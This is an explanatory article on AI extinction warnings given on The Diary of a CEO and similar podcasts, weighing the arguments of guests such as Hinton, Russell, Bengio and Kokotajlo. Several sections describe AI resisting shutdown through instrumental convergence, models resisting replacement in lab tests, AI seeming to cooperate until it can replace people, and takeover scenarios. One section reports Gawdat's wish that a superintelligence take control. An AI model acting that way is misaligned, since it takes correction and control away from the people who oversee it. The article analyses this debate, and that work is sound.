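# AI extinction warnings on The Diary of a CEO and other business and self-improvement podcasts

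## What are these shows, and who hears AI warnings on them?

Business and self-improvement podcasts are long interview shows whose hosts promise listeners a better career, health, income or state of mind. Since 2023, scientists, former technology executives and campaigners have warned on them that artificial intelligence could end humanity. The main example is The Diary of a CEO, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, which Spotify ranked as its second most popular podcast worldwide for 2026. Its guests on AI have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose work on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, and Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who has given three interviews on the subject.

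### The format

An episode of The Diary of a CEO is a filmed conversation between Bartlett and, usually, one guest, lasting one and a half to two hours with breaks for advertisements. People watch it on YouTube or Spotify, or listen to the audio alone. Filming has become common among large podcasts. In 2025, 24 of Spotify's top 50 included video, a third more than the year before, according to The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Hits New Record as Spotify Reveals Most Popular Podcasts* (2025).

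Between 22 October and 13 November 2026, Bartlett's team released new interviews on The Diary Of A CEO on Mondays and Thursdays and, on Fridays, a "most replayed moment", a clip of 23 to 32 minutes from an older interview. The seven new guests in those three weeks were Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, billionaire investor Mark Cuban, a historian of maritime strategy, a Democratic politician from Texas, a political scientist who studies violence, a comedian, and a neurologist. Topics in the Friday clips included marriage contracts and the lasting effects of childhood. Listeners who follow the show for one of these subjects get the others in the same feed, so AI warnings reach people who weren't looking for them.

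The host asks what a listener without special knowledge would ask, and the interviews are meant to give that listener something to use. The neurologist, David Perlmutter, came to talk about dementia, and the chapter headings for his interview include how much sugar is in orange juice and whether any amount of alcohol is safe for the brain. The headings for the interview with the political scientist, Robert Pape, include how likely a third world war is and what the public should do to prepare. The producers open most of their written descriptions with a question to the listener (for Cuban's episode, they ask whether you want to escape a nine-to-five job) and then list four or five things that the guest "explains".

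Interviews about AI follow the same pattern. The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) is a two-hour conversation with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. An early chapter covers why the average person should care about AI, and later ones cover the skills that will still matter and what people can do. The chapter on the odds of human extinction lasts just under seven minutes, and the next two, on jobs and skills, last about twelve minutes together. Chapter headings are only a rough guide to the conversation, but they suggest that the producers expect listeners to care about their own jobs at least as much as about human extinction.

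### From an entrepreneur's diary to a general interview show

Bartlett grew up in Plymouth, dropped out of university after one lecture and in 2014 co-founded Social Chain, a social media marketing company in Manchester. He was still working there when he released the first episode of the podcast on 29 September 2017. The title was fairly literal at first, as Bartlett spent five episodes talking about his own experience as an entrepreneur. He didn't interview anybody else until the sixth, when his guest was the head of a design agency. In Apple Podcasts' *Creator Conversations*, the production team recalled that he wanted to reveal "the more vulnerable side of entrepreneurship" and to keep a record of his own journey.

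The Diary Of A CEO's interest in vulnerability probably made it easy to move beyond business. Actors and therapists could talk about failure and childhood much as founders did, and they soon became regular guests. In 2022 Keites called the show "a podcast about the human mind" in *Forking paths in successful lives*, a review for a British psychologists' magazine. Health became another regular topic, and the BBC later published a critical investigation of how the show covered it. For a time, the show's listing in Apple's podcast directory gave its mission as telling the stories of the world's most influential "people, experts and thinkers", which could include almost anyone.

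Bartlett left Social Chain in 2020, and in 2021 he became an investor on *Dragons' Den*, a BBC programme on which entrepreneurs pitch for money. He then built a media company around the podcast. The show first passed 10 million downloads in a month in 2022, and it had reached 799 episodes by February 2026. The podcast industry still classes it as a business show, and in March 2026 it won the iHeart Podcast Award for the best business and finance show.

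### How large the audience is

Spotify's 2026 rankings, published on 2 December, placed The Diary of a CEO second worldwide, behind the comedian Joe Rogan's show, and sixth in the United States (Stern, *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed*, 2026). The Mel Robbins Podcast, Huberman Lab and On Purpose with Jay Shetty, which belong to the same broad genre, were also in the worldwide top six. A year earlier, TheWrap's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift and The Weeknd Top Spotify's List* (2025) grouped those three with Chris Williamson's Modern Wisdom as "wellness podcasts" and treated their success as a trend.

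The genre is especially popular in Britain. According to Podcasting Today's *Spotify Wrapped reveals shifts in global podcast listening for 2025* (2025), self-improvement podcasts made up more than a quarter of listening to Spotify's 50 most popular podcasts in the UK, and Bartlett's show overtook Rogan's there for the first time.

Podcast rankings differ by platform. *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026* (Stern, 2026) reported that the true-crime show Crime Junkie came first on Apple's US ranking for 2026, followed by the *New York Times* programme The Daily and then Rogan. On Spotify's US ranking, Rogan came first and The Daily was not in the top ten.

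Spotify's counting method is also unclear. Bowie (2025), in *Spotify's Top 50 UK Podcasts*, interpreted a note on the method to mean that Spotify counts minutes listened, and wondered whether this favours long shows. A two-hour interview would then count for far more than a twenty-minute news bulletin with the same number of listeners. The Daily Beast, however, reported that the 2025 figures counted only unique users, which would make length matter much less. Bowie also compares Spotify's data with surveys by Edison, a research firm that asks people about their listening on all platforms, including YouTube. Edison has also ranked The Diary of a CEO as the biggest podcast in the UK. The agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence of the show's UK ranking than either chart alone.

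By late 2026 the show's YouTube channel had more than 19 million subscribers and about 1.7 billion views in total. These are large numbers, but they do not count people who heard a given message:

- A subscriber is an account that once pressed a button. It may never have played an interview about AI.
- A view means that a video started and played for at least a short time. One person can produce many views, and the total for a channel adds short clips to full interviews.
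- A download means that an app fetched the audio file, which many apps do automatically. The file may sit on a phone unplayed.

A profile of Bartlett on Dailymotion credits the show with more than 1 billion streams, "including 50 million monthly listeners in December alone" (December 2024). Streams are plays, so a count of them can't include listeners, who are people. If the 50 million is a count of plays, the number of people was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

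These totals do not separate the AI interviews from the rest or show what share of the audience stayed to the end. They support the modest conclusion that the warnings went out on one of the most widely heard interview shows in the English-speaking world, to an audience of millions, most of whom had not chosen the show for its coverage of AI.

### What the guests mean by their terms

The guests share a small vocabulary, though they do not always use it in the same way.

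Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Catastrophe" is broader, since it could also cover a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves others alive. The Diary Of A CEO's description of the Kokotajlo interview applies the same 70% figure to human extinction in its opening sentence and to "catastrophe" a few lines later. The figure is a subjective probability, meaning how likely Kokotajlo thinks the event is. It wasn't calculated from observed frequencies, because there are none.

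Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Speakers differ on how much of that work it must do, how well it must do it, and when it will arrive. Gawdat thinks AGI is already here, according to The Diary of a CEO's summary of *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), his June interview on the show. In October Mark Cuban told the same audience that AI is a pattern matcher without true human intelligence. The two men may disagree more about what counts as AGI than about what AI can do.

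Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at almost everything. It matters more to the extinction argument than AI that only equals a good office worker, which is not an obvious threat to human survival. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The definition includes "against their interests" because not everyone thinks AI being in control would be harmful. According to the producers, Gawdat wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control, because he regards the people now in charge of AI as the greater danger. A listener who equates AI being in control with catastrophe will not be able to follow him.

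Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help, whereas loss of control is harm that an AI system pursues itself, such as releasing a virus for its own reasons. The remedies differ, because keeping dangerous tools away from criminals doesn't stop an AI system that acts on its own. The producers' titles for two episodes of The Diary of a CEO, *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023) and *Ex Google CEO* (2024), describe AI itself releasing or creating deadly viruses, and listeners can't tell from the titles which danger the guest had in mind.

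### The interviews and the guests

Bartlett released The Diary Of A CEO's first AI warning, *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), on 1 June 2023. Two days earlier the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories. The table lists the show's main interviews on the dangers of AI since then.

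| Date | Guest | Background |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mo Gawdat | Former chief business officer of Google X, Google's innovation arm |
| August 2023 | Sam Harris | Philosopher, neuroscientist and podcast host |
| September 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google |
| June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, formerly at Google |
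| August 2025 | Mo Gawdat | As above |
| September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | Professor of computer science who works on AI safety |
| November 2025 | Tristan Harris | Former design ethicist at Google, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology |
| December 2025 | Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, co-author of a standard AI textbook |
| December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of neural networks and Turing Award winner |
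| June 2026 | Mo Gawdat | As above |
| July 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027* |

Half of these interviews date from June to December 2025. Before that, the show covered the subject only occasionally. The Diary of a CEO's *WARNING By Sam Harris* (2023) featured a guest better known for his books on religion and his own podcast than for work on AI.

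The guests have different kinds of authority. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yampolskiy are academic computer scientists, and Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods they now worry about. Suleyman and Schmidt ran companies that build or use AI. Kokotajlo specialises in forecasting, and Tristan Harris campaigned about the effects of social media before turning to AI. Gawdat, the most frequent guest, spent his career on the business side. He started as a systems engineer at IBM in Egypt, worked at Microsoft for more than seven years, opened up emerging markets for Google from 2007, and left Google X in 2018 to campaign for human happiness. That career prepared him well to explain how people at technology companies think, but it less obviously qualifies him to judge whether a superintelligent machine would turn on its makers. A listener who hears both Gawdat and Hinton described as "ex-Google"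 may give their opinions on that question equal weight.

The Diary Of A CEO also republishes old warnings. On 22 May 2026 it released a clip of Yampolskiy on the future of work, eight months after the original interview, with a note crediting him with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010. On 23 October it released a clip from an earlier interview with Karen Hao, a journalist who has investigated OpenAI and is concerned about who controls the technology. None of the seven new interviews between 22 October and 13 November 2026 was an extinction warning, but two discussed AI. James Talarico, the Texan politician, talked about unemployment and whether billionaires should write the rules for AI, and Cuban explained why he is not a "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

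## What did the guests say about how AI could end humanity?

Most of the guests who warned of extinction on The Diary of a CEO gave versions of the same account. In it, AI becomes much more capable than people and ends up with aims that conflict with theirs. People can't correct it or switch it off, and it gets rid of them, either deliberately or as a side effect of doing something else. The guests also had to explain why companies would keep building something so dangerous. Each guest argued at length for a different part of this account, and they disagreed most about whether people could stay in control. Gawdat gave a different account, in which the danger comes from the people who direct the machines.

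### Misuse and takeover

In The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton asked Bartlett to distinguish between two dangers. The first is people misusing AI, which he said accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He discussed cyberattacks, engineered viruses, corrupted elections and weapons that choose their own targets. The second is that AI becomes so intelligent that it decides it doesn't need us. Hinton said he talks mainly about the second danger because so many people ask whether it is real.

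Most misuse of AI would leave many survivors. Hinton fears losing money to a cyberattack on a Canadian bank, so he has split his and his children's savings between three of them. He also worries that autonomous weapons could let large countries invade small ones without losing their own soldiers. Viruses come closest to an extinction risk. He thinks one person with a grudge and a little knowledge of molecular biology could now use AI to create one, and a small cult could design several for a few million dollars. He worries less about governments making viruses, because they would fear retaliation and an outbreak at home. Killing everyone would still be much harder than killing millions, because a pandemic would have to reach every remote island and submarine crew.

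Hinton said a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would probably use a virus too, since disease wouldn't affect it. But he thought there were so many possible methods that speculating about them was a waste of time, and that researchers should work on making sure AI never wants to do it. Russell made a similar argument in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of The Diary of a CEO. He said people can only imagine methods they already know, such as a pathogen or a nuclear war, just as a dodo could not have explained how dodos would die out. A superintelligence that understood physics better than people do might divert the sun's energy and freeze the Earth, he said, though he accepted that it might simply leave.

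It is reasonable to decline to name a method, since a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. But the answer leaves out important practical obstacles. Hinton himself mentioned one of them: AI would need people for a while to run the power stations. If it killed them, it would lose its electricity, so it would first need robots to replace them. Until then it would have to cooperate, or seem to, and people would have that time to notice that something was wrong.

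### Why AI might become much more capable than people

Hinton's main reason for expecting machines to overtake us is that they can share what they learn. He explained it roughly this way on The Diary Of A CEO. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The network learns by changing these weights. Because it is digital, engineers can run identical copies on two computers. Each copy reads a different part of the internet, and they keep averaging their weights, so each gains from what the other has read.

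People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. To pass on something he has learned, Hinton has to put it into a sentence, and the listener's brain has to work out which connections to change. He estimated that a sentence holds about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second, while digital copies exchange trillions. He called the machines "billions of times better" at sharing information, though his own figures give a ratio of 100 billion or more. A person's knowledge also dies with them, but if somebody has stored a digital network's weights, engineers can build a new machine and run the same network on it.

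The idea came to him towards the end of his ten years at Google, while he was trying to run language models on analog hardware to save energy. At about the same time, a Google system called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, an ability he had long treated as a sign of real understanding.

Hinton's comparison in bits shows that digital copies can pool their experience in a way that people can't, but it doesn't show that AI learns billions of times faster. A sentence is a highly compressed message chosen for a particular listener, whereas a trillion weights are raw numbers. Much of what one copy sends to another may be redundant or may concern a fact that a person could have stated in ten words. Through writing, one person can also teach millions of others at once.

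Hinton conceded that training on human data might stop AI from becoming much more intelligent than humans, but he doubts it, partly because of how neural networks store knowledge. He estimated that GPT-4 stored thousands of times more knowledge than any one person has, with only about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain. To fit that much in, it had to find what different things have in common. When he asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it answered that both are chain reactions, at very different speeds and energies. Hinton thinks AI will find many analogies that no person has seen and will therefore be more creative than people. Nor is human data a limit in every field, since chess and Go programs learned to beat every human player by playing against themselves.

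Russell, Tristan Harris and Kokotajlo focused more on AI that does AI research. On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell illustrated this with invented numbers. A system with an IQ of about 150 designs a better version of itself, with an IQ of 170. That version is better at research, so the next one reaches 250, and people are soon far behind. Russell credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who called it an intelligence explosion in 1965. In the podcast's 2025 episode *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, Harris said an AI company has a few thousand employees who read papers, think up improvements, write code and run experiments. Once an AI system can do all of that, he said, the company can copy it 100 million times. He added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can speed up the invention of better versions of itself.

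Kokotajlo built *AI 2027* around the same process. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help develop the next. Its researchers then find evidence that the latest system has aims of its own, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI eventually wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and builds systems it can supervise. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in September 2025, likewise presents the race between the United States and China as the reason his path to superintelligence is so dangerous.

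The outcome depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. In Russell's example the gains grow, from 20 points to 80. If they instead halved each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 and so on, the system would never get past 190. There is good reason to expect some slowing, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. A hundred million artificial researchers would have to share the same computer chips and would spend much of their time waiting.

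Harris pointed out that AI can improve the design of chips and their supply chains, though factories still take time to build. Russell thinks we already have perhaps a thousand times more computing power than AGI requires but don't understand how to use it. If he is right, a few good ideas could produce very fast progress on existing machines. He still expects AGI later than most heads of AI companies do, because it depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule.

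### Why it might act against people

An AI system that is better than people at everything is a threat only if it does something that harms them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is about the imbalance of power. Humans became more intelligent than gorillas after the two lines split a few million years ago, and gorillas now have no say in whether they continue to exist. Russell told The Diary Of A CEO that intelligence is the ability to bring about what you want in the world, so whoever has more of it tends to get their way. He added that consciousness is irrelevant. His phone beats him at chess because it plays better, and it doesn't need to feel anything to do that.

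The comparison gives people a reason to worry about depending on the goodwill of something more capable, but less reason to think the goodwill would be missing. AI developers design their systems, choose what they learn and test them before release, while gorillas did none of this with humans. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that Yann LeCun, who once worked under him as a researcher and later shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, makes a reply based on this difference. By Hinton's account, LeCun thinks we will always be in control of these machines because we build them and will make them obedient.

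Russell's second comparison, to King Midas, is meant to show why building an obedient machine is so hard. Midas asked the gods to turn everything he touched to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for, so his water, his food and his daughter turned to gold too. For decades, Russell said, researchers built AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it work out how to achieve it. That works for chess, where everyone knows what winning means, but nobody can write down what they want the whole future to be like, and almost any attempt would leave out something important. In Russell's account, giving a sufficiently intelligent machine the wrong objective in effect starts a chess match against it that people will lose.

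The Midas story is out of date as a description of current AI. Chatbots usually understand what people mean by a request, including the parts left unstated, rather than taking it too literally. Russell himself said that machines with fixed objectives were standard only "up until recently". He thinks the newer method is worse, because developers no longer specify the objective. He compared a large language model to a chain-link fence that covers a thousand square miles in the dark. The links stand for about a trillion connections, which training adjusts over and over until the right answers come out at the far end. The finished system may have objectives, but nobody chose them or knows what they are.

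This version of the argument is much harder to answer, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue a different goal, as a dishonest employee does. It also weakens LeCun's reply, since developers who don't fully know what they have built can't be sure they made it obedient.

Bengio's warning concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In The Diary of a CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), he explained why agentic AI could develop goals that we can't control. An agent has to set itself smaller goals on the way to a larger one, and some of these are useful for nearly any task. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, more money and computing power make most jobs easier to finish, and an agent can't finish a job if it has been switched off. It could therefore resist being shut down without hating anyone or valuing its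 own life.

LeCun and other sceptics answer that people seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and that machines have no such history. That is a good reply to the idea that any intelligent being will want to dominate others, but it doesn't address an agent that seeks power because power is useful. Experiments can test whether real systems behave this way, and both Russell and Harris cited laboratory tests in which models resisted being replaced.

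Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub but left open whether it would want to harm us. Someone who keeps a cute cub, he said, had better be sure that it will never want to kill them when it grows up, because by then they won't be able to stop it. He agreed with Bartlett that today's AI is the cub. The comparison is frightening because everyone knows what tigers do, but Hinton noted that AI differs on this point. Tigers are born with instincts, so we know that an adult isn't safe to have around, but "we simply don't know" whether we can make AI not want to hurt us.

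### Whether people could keep control

The guests disagreed most plainly about whether an AI more intelligent than its makers could be made safe. Yampolskiy argued in his September 2025 interview that nobody can guarantee the safety of such a system, and he regards disaster as close to certain if anyone builds one. Three months later Bartlett asked Russell whether it was possible, saying it sounded like a contradiction because if his French bulldog were more intelligent than he was, the dog would be holding the lead. Russell said he thought it was possible, and that people could build AI systems whose only purpose is to further human interests. He has worked on this since about 2013. Asked whether he would press a button to stop all progress in AI, he said "Not yet", because he still sees a decent chance of making it safe.

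To conclude that AI safety will almost certainly fail, Yampolskiy has to assume that the danger recurs, as well as that safety can't be guaranteed. Most aircraft never crash, even though nobody can guarantee that they won't. But if superintelligent AI had a 1% chance of destroying humanity every year, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 37% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. Any constant yearly risk, however small, would eventually make extinction almost certain.

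The risk may not stay constant, though. If it started at 1% a year and researchers halved it every year, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety work can keep up as AI improves. Yampolskiy thinks it is falling further behind. Those who disagree with him can point out that AI systems may help with the research, but that works only if people can trust those systems.

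Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. The machine's purpose would be to further what people want, but it would start out unsure what that is and have to learn it from their behavior. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their reaching for the switch would be evidence that it was doing something they didn't want. Russell hopes researchers could prove mathematically that a system of this kind acts in our interests. The proposal removes the conflict in the Midas story. It is much less clear how to apply it to the language models that companies are building, whose objectives nobody sets, and Russell admitted that the framework has weaknesses. He argued that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that today's companies are not on course to produce it.

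Hinton's position lay in between. He told The Diary Of A CEO that controlling AI "might be hopeless", that we might also manage it, and that it would be crazy to go extinct because we couldn't be bothered to try. The one case he could think of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He said the baby gets its way because the mother has evolved to find its crying unbearable. The example shows that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, which counts against the simplest reading of the gorilla problem. But Bartlett pointed out that not all mothers respond this way.

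Another of Hinton's comparisons shows how differently the guests understood "control". He described a company with a rather dim chief executive, probably the son of the last one, and a brilliant assistant. The chief executive suggests things, the assistant makes them work, and he never realises that he isn't in charge. Hinton called this the good scenario. In the bad one, the assistant starts to wonder why the company needs the chief executive. A listener who defines control as the ability to overrule a machine would say that people had lost it in both scenarios.

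Harris sounded closest to Yampolskiy when he described the present. He told The Diary Of A CEO that AI differs from other technologies because "it is uncontrollable". He argued that a system general enough to find its own way round any problem is useful, but that this generality also makes its behaviour hard to limit. Unlike Yampolskiy, he then called for the leading powers to agree to slow down until they could build AI that people can control, so he evidently thinks this is possible. Bengio presumably disagrees with Yampolskiy too, since he has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design. He favours a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Critics of that idea say that companies will turn any good predictor into an agent, because agents are worth more money.

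Both Bartlett and his audience often asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Russell found this funny. He said a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and would have watched all the films in which people tried. This is a fair answer about superintelligence, but it is less convincing for weaker systems, which run in a few large data centres where their owners can monitor them. People therefore have the best chance of stepping in before AI becomes superintelligent, but they would have to recognise the need in time and be willing to give up a very profitable product.

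### Why companies would carry on

Harris argued that the people who run AI companies believe that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else in business, science and war. Each of them also believes that a rival with worse values will build it if they don't. Racing then looks like the better choice whatever the others do, because it lets a company get ahead if its rivals slow down and avoid being dominated by them if they don't. So they all race and take shortcuts on safety, and each ends up facing a risk that all of them might have preferred to avoid.

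Russell added on The Diary Of A CEO that the heads of these companies can't leave the race on their own, because investors would replace any chief executive who stopped. He valued the prize driving the race at 15 quadrillion dollars and said it attracts more investment the closer it seems to be.

Economists would recognise this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices produce a worse result for everyone. Harris thinks AI is even harder to deal with than that. Everyone knows that a nuclear war would have no winners, which gave the superpowers a reason to negotiate. But he told The Diary Of A CEO that some of the people building AI see their worst case differently, because if AI replaced humanity, they would at least have created the "digital God" that did it. He cited a friend's account of interviews with people at the top of AI companies. This is second-hand evidence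 about the motives of people he didn't name, and listeners couldn't check it. His argument that AI developers are in a race doesn't depend on it, because ordinary commercial competition would be enough to cause one.

Harris argued that the usual defence of racing to build superintelligence, that China will build it if America doesn't, contradicts itself. People accept that the AI we are building is uncontrollable, then worry about China getting there first as if China's version would be controllable. If nobody can control the technology, the winner gains nothing, and the Chinese government has as much reason as anyone to avoid building it. This is probably the best argument he made in the interview. It is less persuasive to people who think control is difficult but achievable, since they believe whoever manages it first would still benefit.

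Harris gave the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can cooperate. Under the 1987 treaty, they phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Bartlett answered with climate change, where decades of warnings have achieved much less because economic incentives discourage action. Climate change is the closer comparison, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals in fridges and hairsprays at a modest cost, while nobody yet has a safe substitute for superintelligence.

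Hinton doesn't expect a slowdown either. He said competition between countries and between companies is too strong, and AI is too useful in too many fields, including warfare. He would focus on making it safe however fast it arrives. Kokotajlo disagrees. He thinks, Rodriguez reports, that the path we are on will end terribly unless we get extremely lucky, and that a safe outcome requires urgent coordination between countries. His later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the United States and China might agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) make clear that it is a proposal, not a prediction.

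### Gawdat's alternative

Gawdat wants a superintelligent machine to take control, which is the outcome guests usually warn against. Several other guests share his distrust of the people now in charge. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that we really need a world government run by intelligent, thoughtful people, but don't have one.

Three outcomes that Harris described as the private calculations of AI leaders help show how Gawdat differs from the other guests. In the first, the AI is benevolent and its owner controls it, which makes the owner something like an emperor. In the second, the AI is benevolent but nobody controls it, and it runs the world. In the third, it is neither benevolent nor controlled, and it wipes everyone out. Gawdat hopes for the second outcome. He fears a case Harris did not list, in which the AI follows the orders of a dangerous person.

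Anyone who prefers a machine ruler has to believe that great intelligence brings good intentions. Other guests gave reasons to doubt this. In Hinton's example of the mother and baby, the mother's care comes from hormones and evolution, not from her intelligence. In Russell's example, humans are far more intelligent than gorillas and have not treated them well. A clever system could be very good at pursuing an aim that people would hate. Gawdat can fairly reply that human rulers aren't guaranteed to have good intentions either. But people can vote out a bad government or outlive a dictator, and they could do neither if they handed power to a superintelligence they had misjudged.

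Even a good outcome with AI might be disappointing. Russell recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines care only about helping people and are rather bored by them. Most humans in the books have nothing useful to do and compete desperately for the few roles that would give them a purpose.

### What the probabilities mean

Listeners to these interviews heard a wide range of numbers, and several of them were not the guest's own.

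| Whose number | Figure | What it refers to | How the audience got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI wipes us out | From Hinton, as a gut feeling |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | AI goes "horribly wrong", or human extinction | From the episode's title and description |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Extinction | From Russell |
| Elon Musk | 30% | Extinction | From Russell |
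| Elon Musk | 20% | Everybody dies | From Harris |
| Unnamed co-founder of an AI company | 20% | Everybody dies | From Harris, who had heard the story from someone else |

Yampolskiy's estimate, 99% or more, is higher than any of these. The two figures for Musk reached the same audience a week apart. The co-founder's 20% was a hypothetical figure, not a forecast. In the story, somebody asked him to imagine a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, and he said he would go ahead. If the story is true, his answer shows his appetite for risk. Bartlett told Harris that he had heard almost the same thing from a friend, but both versions may come from a single conversation, so the second may not confirm the first.

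All these numbers are subjective probabilities. A meteorologist can check a 30% chance of rain against thousands of earlier forecasts and see whether it rained on about 30% of the days with that forecast. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be alive to record it if it did. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that we don't know how to estimate the probability and that his 10 to 20% is "just gut". He called LeCun's confidence extreme, along with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Later in the interview he said that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast", and when he is cheerful he thinks we'll find a way.

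An average of the guests' estimates would mean very little, because it depends on who was invited. The average of Hinton's midpoint, Kokotajlo's 70% and Yampolskiy's 99% is about 61%, but it would be 46% if Bartlett had also invited a sceptic who said 1%. A show that invites people to give warnings will mostly get guests who are worried. The estimates are also not independent. The guests know one another's arguments, and Harris said on air that Hinton and Yampolskiy were saying the same thing as he was.

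The estimates also refer to different events. Hinton's is for extinction, while Kokotajlo's 70%, as The Diary Of A CEO presented it, may include outcomes that leave people alive, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power for ever. Hinton's estimate also depends on his hope that enough clever people with enough resources will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm us. At the end of the interview he said that if we don't work that out, AI is going to take over. Without that research his figure would presumably be much higher than 20%, so it is a mistake to quote 20% as the risk if nobody does anything.

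Russell said that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being, at worse odds than the real game. The chance of dying with one bullet in six chambers is about 17%. The figures he gave for Amodei and Musk are higher than that, and Hinton's range spans it. The comparison strengthens a point Harris also made, that nobody asked the public to consent to the risk. Unlike in Russian roulette, though, nobody knows the actual odds.

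A subjective probability can still be a reason to act. Bartlett told Harris about a billionaire friend who thinks that even a 5% chance of the worst outcomes would be too high to justify going on. The arithmetic supports the friend's view, since even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This won't persuade people who think the true probability is a tiny fraction of 1%, or those who expect AI to save a comparable number of lives through better medicine. To change their minds, a guest would have to show that advanced AI is likely to have harmful aims that people couldn't correct, and Hinton says nobody yet knows whether that is true.

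## How did warnings about extinction become career and life advice?

Bartlett began his first AI warning, the 2023 interview with Gawdat, by asking why the subject mattered to the person who had just clicked on the podcast. AI might kill everyone, and it might also take that person's job. Guests can give an individual far more advice about losing a job than about extinction, so conversations that start with the survival of humanity often end with what to study, whether to save and whom to spend time with.

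Bartlett had long assumed that listeners wanted personal topics. In a transcript on the website The Singju Post, he recalls asking his researchers to look into happiness and leave out AI before an earlier conversation with Gawdat. He thought everyone cared about happiness and nobody cared about AI. By 2023 he had changed his mind about AI, but he still wanted to know what somebody pushing a pram or driving to work should do about it. Gawdat said what investors and software developers should do. When Bartlett asked again about the individual, Gawdat agreed that the individual was what mattered, then asked if he could also talk about governments.

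### How Hinton came to recommend plumbing

Hinton put joblessness on his list of dangers, straight after autonomous weapons. He argued that AI differs from earlier inventions such as cash machines, which left many bank tellers with jobs and more interesting work. A machine that can do all routine mental work, in his view, leaves displaced workers with no obvious alternative work. He gave the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes, but now a chatbot drafts it and she checks it in five, so the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job. Hinton allowed for exceptions such as healthcare, saying that people would happily use five times as much of it if doctors became five times as efficient.

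Bartlett then asked about Hinton's children and what career advice he would give people in a world of superintelligence. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Hinton's answer covers "the meantime". He said machines will take a long time to match people at physical work, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Bartlett added that this would last until the humanoid robots showed up. Hinton never named a career for a world with superintelligence. He had already told Bartlett that it would be better than people at everything, so he was recommending a trade for the years before it arrives.

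Next Bartlett played a clip of Elon Musk answering a similar question from the interviewer David Faber in May 2023. Musk advised children to follow their hearts, do work they found interesting or fulfilling, and be useful to society. Then he admitted that thinking about AI too hard was demotivating, and that he needed "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to keep working. He also wondered whether his companies were worth the time he had given up with friends and family. The transcript of the Hinton episode splits Musk's words between Hinton and Bartlett, which makes this doubt look like Bartlett's, but CNBC's original transcript shows that it was Musk's.

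The clip, as transcribed, also skips a passage. Musk had been asking how people would find meaning even if AI turned out well and granted every wish. On Bartlett's show, his words followed a remark about mass joblessness, so he seemed to be worrying about AI turning out badly.

Like Bartlett, Faber had moved from extinction to career advice. He asked Musk how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and a few minutes later he ended the interview by asking how to advise his son, who was about to start work. Business journalists and podcast hosts both talk to people with careers, and many have children, so the question probably comes naturally to both.

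The clip led Hinton back to the larger danger. He said he could see the threat intellectually but had not come to terms with what superintelligence might do to his children's future. He was 77 and said he would be "out of here soon", while his children would still be around. When Bartlett asked what he feared, Hinton talked about AI taking over and getting rid of people. Bartlett then asked whether he was also worried about the children's jobs, which brought the conversation back to careers within a couple of minutes. Plumbers came up again as less at risk than paralegals, and Bartlett said he was going to become a plumber.

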